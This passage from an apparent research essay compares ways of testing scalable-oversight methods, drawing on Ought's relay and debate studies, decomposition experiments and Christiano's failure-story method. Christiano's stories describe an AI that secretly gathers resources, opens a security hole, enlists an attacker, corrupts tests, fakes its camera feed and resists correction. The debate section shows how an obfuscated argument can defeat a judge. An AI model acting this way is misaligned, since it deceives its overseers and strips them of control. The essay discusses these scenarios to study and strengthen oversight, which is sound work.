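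He also warns that the first method soon becomes unmanageable, because K tasks can be arranged in K! orders, which is already 3,628,800 for ten tasks. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives a shortcut for independent tests that must all be passed. Dividing the resources each test needs by its probability of failing, and running the tests from the lowest score to the highest, uses the fewest resources on average. Steinhardt's easy task scores 30/0.1 = 300 and his hard one 240/0.6 = 400, so the easy task goes first, as in the full calculation. In the company's plan, F scores 1/0.435 = 2.3 and E scores 4/0.933 = 4.3, so F should indeed go first. If the team could run E for less than about 2.1 units, E should go first instead.

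A matching rule applies when one success is enough, such as when looking for any version of a technique that works. The tester should divide the time each version takes to test by its probability of success, and test the versions from the lowest score to the highest. A version that takes one week and has a 10 per cent chance should come before one that takes four weeks and has a 20 per cent chance, because their scores are 10 and 20. Both rules require the results to be independent. If the results can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for finding the best order in every case.

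Steinhardt recommends looking for quick ways to check whether each part of a project is feasible before completing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset can first download a few thousand examples and read some. Someone building a system from three components can temporarily replace a difficult one with a version that cheats, for example by using the test answers, to see how well the whole system could perform at best. The experts who divide the programs in test F serve the same purpose as this temporary replacement.

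His view of failed attempts also explains why a failure in E has a likelihood ratio so close to 1. To use his example, a researcher who tries a broad idea once and fails may have tried 0.1 per cent of the possible ways to carry it out. He is therefore less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless they include an explanation of the failure.

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) also wrote about "information per unit time", but he was thinking of experiments that distinguish between rival explanations. Platt argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing much faster than other fields because their researchers regularly followed four steps. They listed alternative hypotheses, designed an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, carried it out cleanly, and repeated the process with the remaining hypotheses.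 One of his examples is benzene, which should have five ways to attach two substituents if the bonds in its ring alternate, and three if the bonds are all equivalent. Chemists found three, which excluded alternating bonds.

Splitting the possibilities evenly reduces the number of tests needed. With eight equally likely explanations and perfectly reliable tests, a researcher who halves the list each time needs three tests, each providing one bit of information. Checking the explanations one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average, and the first provides only 0.54 bits. If the code team's month ends in failure, giving expert programmers the same pieces and instructions would be more useful than another month of general tinkering, whatever the result. If the experts succeed, the trouble probably lies in what non-experts can judge. If they fail too, it probably lies in the instructions or the way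 the team divided the programs.

Platt suggested asking of any experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" He wanted every possible outcome to exclude something, as nearly as possible. Neither test meets that standard, because E would come close to excluding a hypothesis only if it succeeded, and F only if it failed. Platt's essay influenced fields from ecology to psychology, according to *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, but also drew severe criticism for idealising the fields it favoured and for weaknesses in its history and philosophy. In practice, alignment experiments rarely exclude anything outright. Even a failure in F leaves a 3 per cent chance that the method works, and the right explanation may be one that nobody has considered.

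### When the probabilities are guesses

All of these calculations start from the team's guesses, which there is good reason to distrust. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed language-processing researchers pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better. Panels of five, voting by majority, were right on 48.9 per cent of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Because the sample was small, the panels' true accuracy could have been anywhere from roughly 35 to 63 per cent. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4 per cent of the same 45.

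In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts predicted the outcomes of experiments correctly only about 20 per cent of the time, but their accuracy was 80 per cent on the outcomes they considered most feasible to predict and 5 per cent on those they considered infeasible. A team might therefore ask its advisers what result they expect and how predictable they think it is, and use a wide range wherever they call it unpredictable.

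Records of past experiments help predict the results of new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked an AI model to predict how much various changes would improve AI systems. Its ranking of the changes had an average correlation of 0.506 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. When the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.774. In the setting with the fewest records, only 34, it rose from 0.48 to 0.62. Measured gains from many similar experiments are easier to predict than whether a new oversight method works at all. Still, an alignment group that writes down its predictions and results could assemble 34 records within a few years.

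Some conclusions barely depend on the exact estimates. After a pass in F, the odds that the method works are 1.02, and the company needs odds of 3, so F stays worthless to the company unless the estimates are wrong by a combined factor of 2.9. The prior would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.56, or the loss fall from 300 to 102, or the chance that a bad method passes fall from 0.40 to 0.14. The funder's preference for F over E also holds for any prior from 0.18 to 0.82 and, with the other numbers unchanged, for any chance up to 0.81 that a bad method passes. Several large errors in the same direction could still overturn that preference.

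The value of E to the company is much more fragile, because it depends on the 0.01 chance of a false success. At 0.02 the value falls from 3.9 to 1.8, and at 0.03 it is zero. People are bad at telling such small probabilities apart. The team can calculate the chance of a false success through luck. Someone guessing on forty programs would get thirty or more right only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The chance of one through easy flaws or leaked answers is harder to quantify, and the company should spend its effort on ruling those out. The value of E to the funder is also fragile, because a failure lowers the probability to 0.26, only just below the threshold. With a prior of 0.35, a failure would no longer change the decision.

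In two cases, estimating a single probability is enough to limit how much a result can change the odds that a technique works. If a working technique has probability s of succeeding in an existence-proof experiment, a failure lowers those odds by at most the fraction s. When s is 0.20, the odds fall by at most a fifth, whatever the chance of a false success. If a technique that doesn't work has probability f of passing a necessary-condition test, a pass multiplies the odds by at most 1/f. A test that half of all such techniques would pass can therefore at most double the odds.

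The gains and losses are guesses too, and people may disagree about them more than about the evidence. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations from benefits and harms put the treatment threshold at around a 2 to 3 per cent probability of disease, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 per cent. One suggested explanation is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating. If a developer thinks relying on a faulty safeguard would do a hundred times as much harm as relying on a working one would do good, the probability that the safeguard works must reach 0.99 to justify relying on it. Reaching that threshold from a prior of 0.3 takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 233, and a success in E supplies 20.

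## Looking for a demonstration: experiments on amplification

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested factored cognition by having people write programs in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes and then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A clear success would have been an existence proof for the part of amplification that comes before training.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

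The researcher Buck Shlegeris came up with the idea for the game. Ought took its problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical insight and a working program. One easy problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem. Later players also received the notes and code that earlier players had left in a shared document and code editor. The chain ended when someone entered an answer that the website accepted. Ought expected that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem, and that the relay would be much slower.

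Between September and November, 103 programmers began 40 problems, and 25 of the chains grew beyond five people. They put in 48 hours of work and solved four problems.

That works out to 288 turns, or an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person working alone would have needed. A relay that took three times as long as one person would have needed between 1 and 4.5 hours. So even if the method worked at that speed, many chains probably stopped too early to show it.

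The longest chain worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Its 41 players made substantial progress over almost seven hours, but one faulty line of code was still there when the last player's turn began. Each player had ten minutes, which was hardly enough to understand the large program and find the mistake. More turns don't help much with a job like this, because each new player has to start by understanding the same things. One participant said that the best turns came when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could do without understanding the whole problem.

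The count of four is also less informative than it looks. On one problem, the players' answer was off by only one part in a hundred million, and Ought counted it as unsolved. On another, Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. But according to one participant, whose account was published only secondhand, someone usually ended up ignoring the notes and solving the whole problem in a single turn. Solving a problem that way isn't evidence that people can split problems up.

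Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that he could conclude little about the larger scientific question. The groups found the problems hard, and he could not tell whether this was due to the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else. The experiment had no comparison that could separate these explanations. For example, nobody solved the same problems alone under the same conditions, so Ought said only that inexperienced players in a relay were "probably" less efficient than people working normally.

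Goldhaber also said that a success would have led to competitions between teams to find the best strategies, but he named no decision that depended on a failure. Ought stopped using the relay and in 2019 used software called Mosaic, which arranges subtasks in a tree so that different people can answer them independently. If factored cognition depends on that structure, even a decisive failure of the relay would have been little evidence against factored cognition.

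### A failure that a supporter expected

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah wrote down a forecast for a harder puzzle. Shlegeris had used this puzzle to explain the game and thought he could probably solve it in five hours. Shah expected the relay to be more than fifty times slower than he would be alone. If one person needed five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players at ten minutes each. His intuition was that a relay would never solve the puzzle unless one player could solve it directly in under ten minutes.

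He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, which are closer to the ones Ought used, though he was quite uncertain. He thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer and leave later players to write the code. Shah has since said that he anticipated the results. He was right that explaining things in ten minutes is hard, and perhaps right about a player ignoring the others. Four solutions in 40 attempts fits less well with his view that a 45-minute problem was "much more doable".

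The forecast helps explain why the experiment changed few minds. A failure had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a supporter of amplification who already expected a relay to struggle.

Shah has given two different accounts of why Ought chose hard cases. In the comment that is very probably his, the reason was that success on a very demanding task would support a safety story. In a later discussion, he recalled that Ought had focused on the hardest cases to find the shakiest parts of factored cognition, and guessed that Ought had thought a negative outcome quite plausible. He warned that his memory of this was uncertain.

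The relay suited neither purpose well. Its players had little time to keep improving their methods until something worked, and it had no controls to show that a failure came from splitting the work. Ought described the project as exploratory.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

After Ought switched to breaking down the evaluation of expert work, it tested whether people could check an argument without seeing all of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each looked at one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was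 to be true. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without any argument ("depth 0") did no better than chance, with a median estimate of 50 per cent for both true and false claims. Accuracy was 0.65 when the argument consisted of quotations ("depth 1") and 0.69, or 34 trees out of 49, when it consisted of subclaims, each with its own quotations ("depth 2").

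Ought reached these figures by choosing two settings after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely, so one setting determined whose estimate to use for a step, for instance the lowest or the middle one. The other determined how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. Ought chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. The same procedure gave an accuracy of 0.55 at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence. Three examples of other settings at depth 2 gave 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55, the last of which is no better than the result at depth 0.

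Ought acknowledged all this and called the method brittle. The study shows that, with suitable settings, people who each see one step can separate some true claims from false ones. Ought would have had to test the same settings on new reviews to show that they work in general.

Amplification also needs accuracy to stay steady, and preferably improve, as trees get deeper. Accuracy did not differ significantly between depths 1 and 2, even though some of the depth-2 judges had slightly more text to read. A rough calculation suggests how much better judges would have to be at evaluating steps in deeper trees. At depth 2, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims, and the average tree had 4.2 steps. If steps pass or fail independently, judges must have accepted about 81 per cent of the steps in those trees, since 0.81^4.2 is about 0.42. With the same amount of branching, a depth-5 tree would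 have about 156 steps, and judges would have to accept 99.4 per cent of them just to accept the same share of true claims.

Ought's examination of individual mistakes is in some ways more useful than the accuracy figures. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the critic meant as a comment on immature adults. The remarks that made this clear were scattered over a review of up to 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert could quote only 200. If that is typical, some evidence becomes less convincing when people cut it into pieces. But a better format might also have solved the problem. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert explain the point instead of only quoting, though it had not tried this when it published.

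Ought employees built the trees. They knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. These favourable conditions make the modest accuracy more worrying for the method. But Ought thought the wide disagreement was a sign that judges had not understood the task clearly enough, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. As with the relay, a supporter of the method had good grounds to blame the set-up.

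### A programme that ended without a verdict

Ought hoped to show next that accuracy rises with depth, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Its list of work on factored cognition includes no later experiments with human judges. The latest entries, from September 2022, are a programming library and a tutorial for people who want to combine many language model calls in one program.

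Wei Dai asked what became of the experiments in the only comment under Evans's announcement of the film-review study, and nobody had answered there by September 2025. Outsiders can explain the silence in at least two ways. Ought may have concluded that it could not get judges to agree, or it may have seen that language models were improving and decided that building tools was a better use of its time. The experiments would have stopped in either case, so their stopping is very weak evidence about factored cognition.

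A programme can avoid leaving readers in this position by stating in advance what would make it stop. Ought could have said, for example, that it would give up on film reviews unless depth-3 trees were at least ten percentage points more accurate than depth-1 trees on fresh material. It could also have published a paragraph at the end about what the team now believed and why it was leaving. That would have taken a few hours, and other researchers would have known whether to take up the work.

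### Early demonstrations with models

Experiments with models don't require recruiting and training people, and they can include the training step that Ought's studies left out. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports an experiment that included this step, on algorithmic tasks. The system built its own training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems, and it learned complex behaviours efficiently without any external reward. The result shows that the loop of amplification and training can work on problems with exact answers when the researchers supply a good way of splitting them. It does not show whether the loop would work if somebody had to find the split.

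OpenAI moved to ordinary language in 2021 with a model that summarised books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. A person could judge a single step without reading the whole book. This was an existence proof for a task that people care about, but the plan for dividing the task was again fixed. Summarising also suits a fixed plan unusually well, because most passages make sense with a little context. But the first summaries may leave out a detail in chapter two that becomes important only in chapter thirty.

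The research group EleutherAI used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to compare tasks that had a known procedure with tasks that did not. GPT-3 evaluated simple nested arithmetic expressions correctly 15 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and 66 per cent of the time when it worked outwards from the innermost brackets, one step at a time. Padding the direct prompt to the same length did not help, so the improvement came from the steps themselves. With three levels of nesting, stepwise accuracy fell to 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for direct answers.

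On word problems with five possible answers, where guessing would score 20 per cent, GPT-3 given worked examples scored about 21 per cent in one step and 22 per cent in two. Its success on nested brackets was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on problems whose steps nobody had laid out. EleutherAI suggested that the problems were noisily written and that the worked examples left large conceptual leaps unexplained, so the failure doesn't show that word problems are hard to split into steps. Later models are far better at them.

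### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model (LLM) the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made an average of one mistake per thousand moves would have about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of completing them all without a mistake.

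The system, called MAKER, made a separate call to the model for each move. The call contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. MAKER asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If the model is right with probability p on each call, and errors are independent, the chance of completing s moves is at least

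[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With an error rate of one in a thousand and k = 3, this is 99.9 per cent. MAKER used k = 3 with a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, and made every move correctly.

The relay players had no such protection. Each continued from where the previous player stopped, so one player's mistake carried over to everyone after them. MAKER settles each move by a vote before passing it on. But voting works only if errors are fairly independent. The model had unusual trouble with some moves for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When MAKER repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent.

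This is a very strong existence proof of a narrow claim: a system built from a small model can carry out more than a million dependent steps without an error when it is given the strategy and a definition of a step. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both to separate executing a plan from the insight needed to make one. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to split. They also tried a more general version, in which some model calls propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. Early results were promising on multiplying large numbers, another task with a well-known procedure.

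### Models that choose their own splits

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes closer to the open question because the model decides how to divide the work. A long input stays in a programming environment instead of going directly to the model, which writes code to inspect it, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls. In the main experiments, GPT-5 did the planning and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

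The scores below, out of 100, come from three tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model must answer questions using information spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires the same for nearly every pair of entries.

| Set-up | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
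| With code, no delegation | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of delegation | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The second row is a valuable control. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents were too long to fit in its input, and storing them outside the model solved most of that problem without any delegation. But on OOLONG-Pairs, each additional level of delegation raised the score substantially. Ought had hoped to find this pattern in its trees, though OOLONG-Pairs is an artificial task with only 20 questions. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. When the open model Qwen3-Coder did all the work, a second level of delegation lowered its OOLONG score from 48 to 26, partly because its code often contained syntax errors.

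Another experiment distinguishes a model's ability to find a useful way to split a problem from its ability to use one. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 difficult problems made of interdependent parts. Letting it delegate parts of the work raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent and its chess score from 36.6 to 93.0. But its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, these two scores rose to 32.0 and 46.0, higher than when the model worked alone. Useful splits therefore existed, and GPT-5.2 could use them, but it often failed to find them without help. Newer models may need fewer hints. A researcher who had run only the version without hints could easily have concluded that the mathematics problems could not be usefully split.

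*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication on OOLONG with two other models, had mixed results. One level of delegation raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6 to 60.0. Both models did worse with two levels than with one, but each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, which is too few to tell whether DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7 is real. DeepSeek's initial score of 0 is also misleading. Wang noticed that in an early run it had found the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format, so some of the apparent benefit of delegation may have come from better formatting.

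Other work suggests that how well a split works depends on what will carry out the pieces. In *TaReD*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) organised an AI agent's software tools by what they can do, so that the agent could split a task into pieces its tools could handle. This raised the success rate on complex real-world tasks by up to 40 percentage points over the methods they compared it with, though that was the largest gain among several comparisons. These tasks are much closer to open-ended work than the Towers of Hanoi is, but success on each one could still be recognised.

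*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) includes a less encouraging case. Three general-purpose models had to infer programs from example inputs and outputs. Decomposition tripled the number of problems Llama-3.1-8B solved, from 5 to 15 out of 200, but that is still too few for the method to be useful in practice. None of the three models solved more than 20.

Even a correct decomposition can make a model's answers worse. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when it followed a correct decomposition supplied by the researchers. The model lacked the intermediate facts and had probably reached its direct answers by a shortcut. This complicates supervising a model through its steps, because the steps a person can check may not be the ones that produce the model's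 best answers.

### Whether the result stays aligned

These experiments all measure whether a system gets the right answer, but amplification is also supposed to make the system safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarises the safety argument as the idea that every capability and behaviour of the stronger system comes from human supervision. If that holds, the stronger system should have no aims that its supervisors did not give it.

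The recent demonstrations do not meet this condition. GPT-5 and gpt-4.1-mini had learned most of what they could do before anyone put them into a tree, so they could already have had unwanted tendencies. Zhang and colleagues trained one small model to delegate better, but the examples of planning came from a much larger model, not a trusted overseer. The 2018 experiment on algorithmic tasks ran the full loop, but a system trained on such tasks has little opportunity to show bad intentions.

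Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps could make AI safer because a call that sees only one step has little influence, people can audit it more easily, and separate calls would find it harder to collude. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the Hanoi experiment did not test them. Voting protects against occasional mistakes but not against shared ones. If a model gives a harmful answer at some step with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.4, then with k = 3 the right answer wins with probability 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or about 0.23, which is worse than asking once. Another objection, a theoretical one, is that steps that look harmless separately can add up to a harmful whole.

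An experiment on this question would have to include a misaligned model in the tree, for example by giving one call in twenty to a model trained to sabotage the task, and measure how often the final answer is corrupted. A system that solved every problem in the relay experiment could still fail this test.

### A relay study whose failure would be informative

Ought could have designed the relay to learn more from a failure. It might have tested the claim that trained programmers, taking ten-minute turns, can solve at least half of a set of new problems with at most four hours of work on each, when the problems each typically take one programmer an hour.

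The study needs 40 problems, written by someone outside the team so that no answers are online. Seventy programmers first spend eight hours each on practice relays, while the team improves its rules for notes and handovers. If practice results are still rising at the end, the training continues, because otherwise a supporter could blame inexperience. The team then freezes the rules. It runs every problem in five ways, each with a limit of four hours:

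- one person working alone
- six turns of 40 minutes
- twelve turns of 20 minutes
- 24 turns of ten minutes
- 24 turns of ten minutes, starting from a plan by someone who has already solved the problem.

With 70 players, the team can arrange the turns so that nobody gets the same problem twice. Everyone, including the people who work alone, uses the same document and code editor.

The claim fails if the ordinary ten-minute chains solve 14 problems or fewer. If they could really solve half of such problems, a score that low would have a probability of about 4 per cent. If they could solve only a quarter, it would have a probability of about 95 per cent. The result would therefore be more than twenty times as probable in the second case as in the first. The other arrangements help to explain a failure:

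| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People working alone solve fewer than 32 | The problems or the software were at fault, so there is no verdict |
| The 40-minute chains do well and the ten-minute chains fail | Ten minutes is too short |
| The ten-minute chains fail without a plan and do well with one | Players can carry out a good split but cannot find it |
| Every chain fails, even with a plan | Handing work over in this format costs too much |

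A supporter could still argue that a tree would have worked where a chain did not, or that AI systems would split the problem better than people do. Before the test, the team should write down which of these replies it would accept and what experiment would then settle the matter. It could also run the same design with language models as players, since each call starts with no memory of the problem. The result would then apply to those models.

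The test would take up to 800 hours of players' time and the training another 560, about 28 times as much as the original relay. Ought could have supplied these 1,360 hours in about nine weeks, since its participants were working more than 150 hours a week by October 2019. The team could save time by starting with the people working alone and the chains that have a plan, which need at most 320 hours. If the people working alone succeed and the chains fail even with a plan, ten-minute turns without a plan are very unlikely to do better, so the team can skip those and use the remaining hours for longer turns.

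## Looking for a refutation on paper: failure stories and hard cases

Even a well-designed relay study could take 1,360 hours of players' time before it counted against ten-minute turns. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, looks for refutations that need no players. In *My research methodology* (2021), he rejects a training algorithm as soon as he finds one failure story that holds up. A failure story is a concrete, plausible account of how the algorithm would produce an "egregiously misaligned" model, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

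One story, even an unlikely one, is enough because he is testing a universal claim, that the algorithm avoids egregious misalignment however the facts about neural networks turn out. The algorithm must also be competitive, so that developers who use it do not fall far behind those who don't.

### Christiano's procedure

Christiano alternates between proposing algorithms and attacking them:

1. Propose an algorithm.
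2. Tell a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model or cannot compete.
3. Add detail to the story. If it contradicts itself or a known fact about the world, throw it out.
4. If the story stands, change the algorithm to deal with it, or look for a new one.
5. If no story comes to mind, specify the algorithm more precisely, which usually makes a failure easier to find. If a precise algorithm still survives, build it and see how it works in practice.
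6. If every algorithm fails, try to combine the stories into one that covers a whole class of algorithms, or even all of them.

He estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an algorithm that survives. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. He would also count a general explanation of why alignment is impossible as a victory.

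Christiano thought looking for a failure story could be quicker than experimenting, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice. He could also use simple or extreme cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too, and he did not need to know what future AI would look like. One reader objected that an algorithm has to withstand every plausible story, and checking that takes much more than a quick test. This is true if the goal is to accept an algorithm, but the method is still a fast way to reject one.

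### From human feedback to imitative generalization

His first case is an AI system that learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do, and it chooses a plan that gains influence in ways it can predict but they cannot see. It secretly gathers resources and uses them to stage a convincing fiction in front of its cameras, which people rate above any real outcome.

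Christiano then added details. The system might change some configuration files to create a security hole and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the system's job were to design a computing cluster, the attacker could corrupt the tests of the cluster's performance. None of this contradicted anything he knew, so he rejected the algorithm, although he was far from certain that this would happen.

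An obvious repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed, as in amplification and debate. Christiano's failure story for this whole family of methods concerns **inaccessible information**, which a model has but its overseers cannot extract. Suppose that the system found its model of the world by searching through a vast number of candidates for one that predicts videos well. That model also predicts events off-screen, such as what code is running on a computer. The search was far bigger than anything the system can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to remember, so nobody can split it into pieces for assistants or debaters to check. Developers can refuse to use the model and fall behind, or use it without being able to find out what is happening off-screen, where a plan may be tampering with the cameras.

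**Imitative generalization** is a proposed answer to this problem. Developers search only among models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. They pick one that people find plausible and that lets them predict the data. People could then use that model to work out whether somebody has hacked the cameras.

In Christiano's failure story for the simplest version, the search settles on a model that simulates the world as atoms. The simulated atoms include the computer that stores the data, so the data can be read directly from the simulation. A model that also explained how atoms make up people and cameras would be more complicated, so it would have a lower prior probability, and it would predict the data no better. The search would therefore leave out that explanation, which the overseers need.

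Christiano looked more closely and found a flaw in this story, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the flaw was easy to fix. A real system would have to use some higher-level concepts, and these could still be simpler than human ones, or just alien. The overseers would be no better off, so Christiano went back to improving the algorithm.

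### Objections to failure stories

Many people doubt that such stories reveal much about real neural networks, which do not simulate atoms or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano replies that capable models will probably take some steps that resemble simple reasoning, and that he knows of no alignment technique that works because a model is complicated. As a model gets bigger and messier, it becomes more likely that some part has a given good property, but less likely that every part does.

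That reply is fair if a technique must work on every model, but it helps less if the technique only has to work on the models that training actually produces. Training on human ratings failed on the first story, yet developers have used it widely. Christiano does not treat the stories as forecasts. In the comments, he says much of his optimism comes from thinking that developers may get by without a technique that works on every model until early AI systems have completely changed the situation.

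The meaning of "plausible" is also unclear. A computer scientist can show that an algorithm is slow by specifying every point and line of a network on which it takes a long time to run, but nobody can specify everything in a story about the world. Christiano accepts that algorithm theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. But he points out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that precise definitions came later.

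Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. He had not always acted so quickly. Shah recalled an early objection to amplification, that people who each know only one of two languages could not translate between them. Christiano remembered discussing it in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he still thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental additions. The objection had hardly changed in those two years, but he had come to see more clearly what a safe system would have to do.

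He also did not expect paper arguments to be enough. He thought they would at best provide a convincing case and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story. Researchers would still need experiments to measure, for example, whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as an unaligned one or 101 times as much. He thought there was a roughly even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

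### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The strongest case against an oversight method came partly from experiments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, when a debater used vague words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the new rules let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But the researchers found no remedy for the **obfuscated argument**, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the mistake.

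A small example from logic shows how to build one. Suppose that a dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. The debater picks three other statements, A, B and C, each of which is as likely to be true as false as far as anyone knows. F follows from "A" and "A implies F". The debater supports each of these with two more claims:

1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A.
3. C implies that A implies F.
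4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 together prove A, and claims 3 and 4 prove that A implies F, so all four together prove F. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, which means that exactly one of the four claims is false:

| If | the false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | 1 |
| A is false and B is false | 2 |
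| A is true and C is true | 3 |
| A is true and C is false | 4 |

Both debaters know there is a mistake, but each claim has only a one in four chance of containing it. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one mistake, so a judge would have to check 973 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

The honest debater can't win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument. The two cases look much the same to the judge, since every claim the judge checks in the honest argument is true, and so is nearly every claim in the dishonest one.

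In ordinary language, the debater looks for a claim that would support the answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and is about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. Repeating this many times produces either a true claim to defend or a collection of false ones from which almost anything follows. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For comparison, they also partly wrote out two honest arguments. Each was less than half complete at about 30 claims, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

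Other researchers, including Irving, had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. The trials also showed that people can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, in a way that looks like honest argument. However, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts. If physicists new to the debates could find most of them, the problem would be much less serious for questions of this kind.

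The finding defeats Barnes and Christiano's hope that debate could check any answer backed by an argument whose steps people can understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to write down. The original theory of debate supported this hope by showing that a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find any mistake. With realistic debaters, the guarantee shrinks to roughly the class MA, whose problems have proofs short enough to write out in full and check.

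Many sound judgements do not come with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. After years of experience, an expert may be rightly 90 per cent sure of something without being able to set out such an argument. Amplification has a similar difficulty, because a model can split a question into subquestions it does not know how to answer, and overseers cannot always distinguish this from a good split without going through the whole tree of subquestions.

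On this view, debate can still be trusted if the argument is small enough to search or if overturning the conclusion would take many mistakes. Later theoretical work has developed both possibilities.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making the debater write down every step. The opponent can then find a wrong step and point to it, and a person has to judge only that step. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person might check a few sentences of a contract instead of the whole thing.

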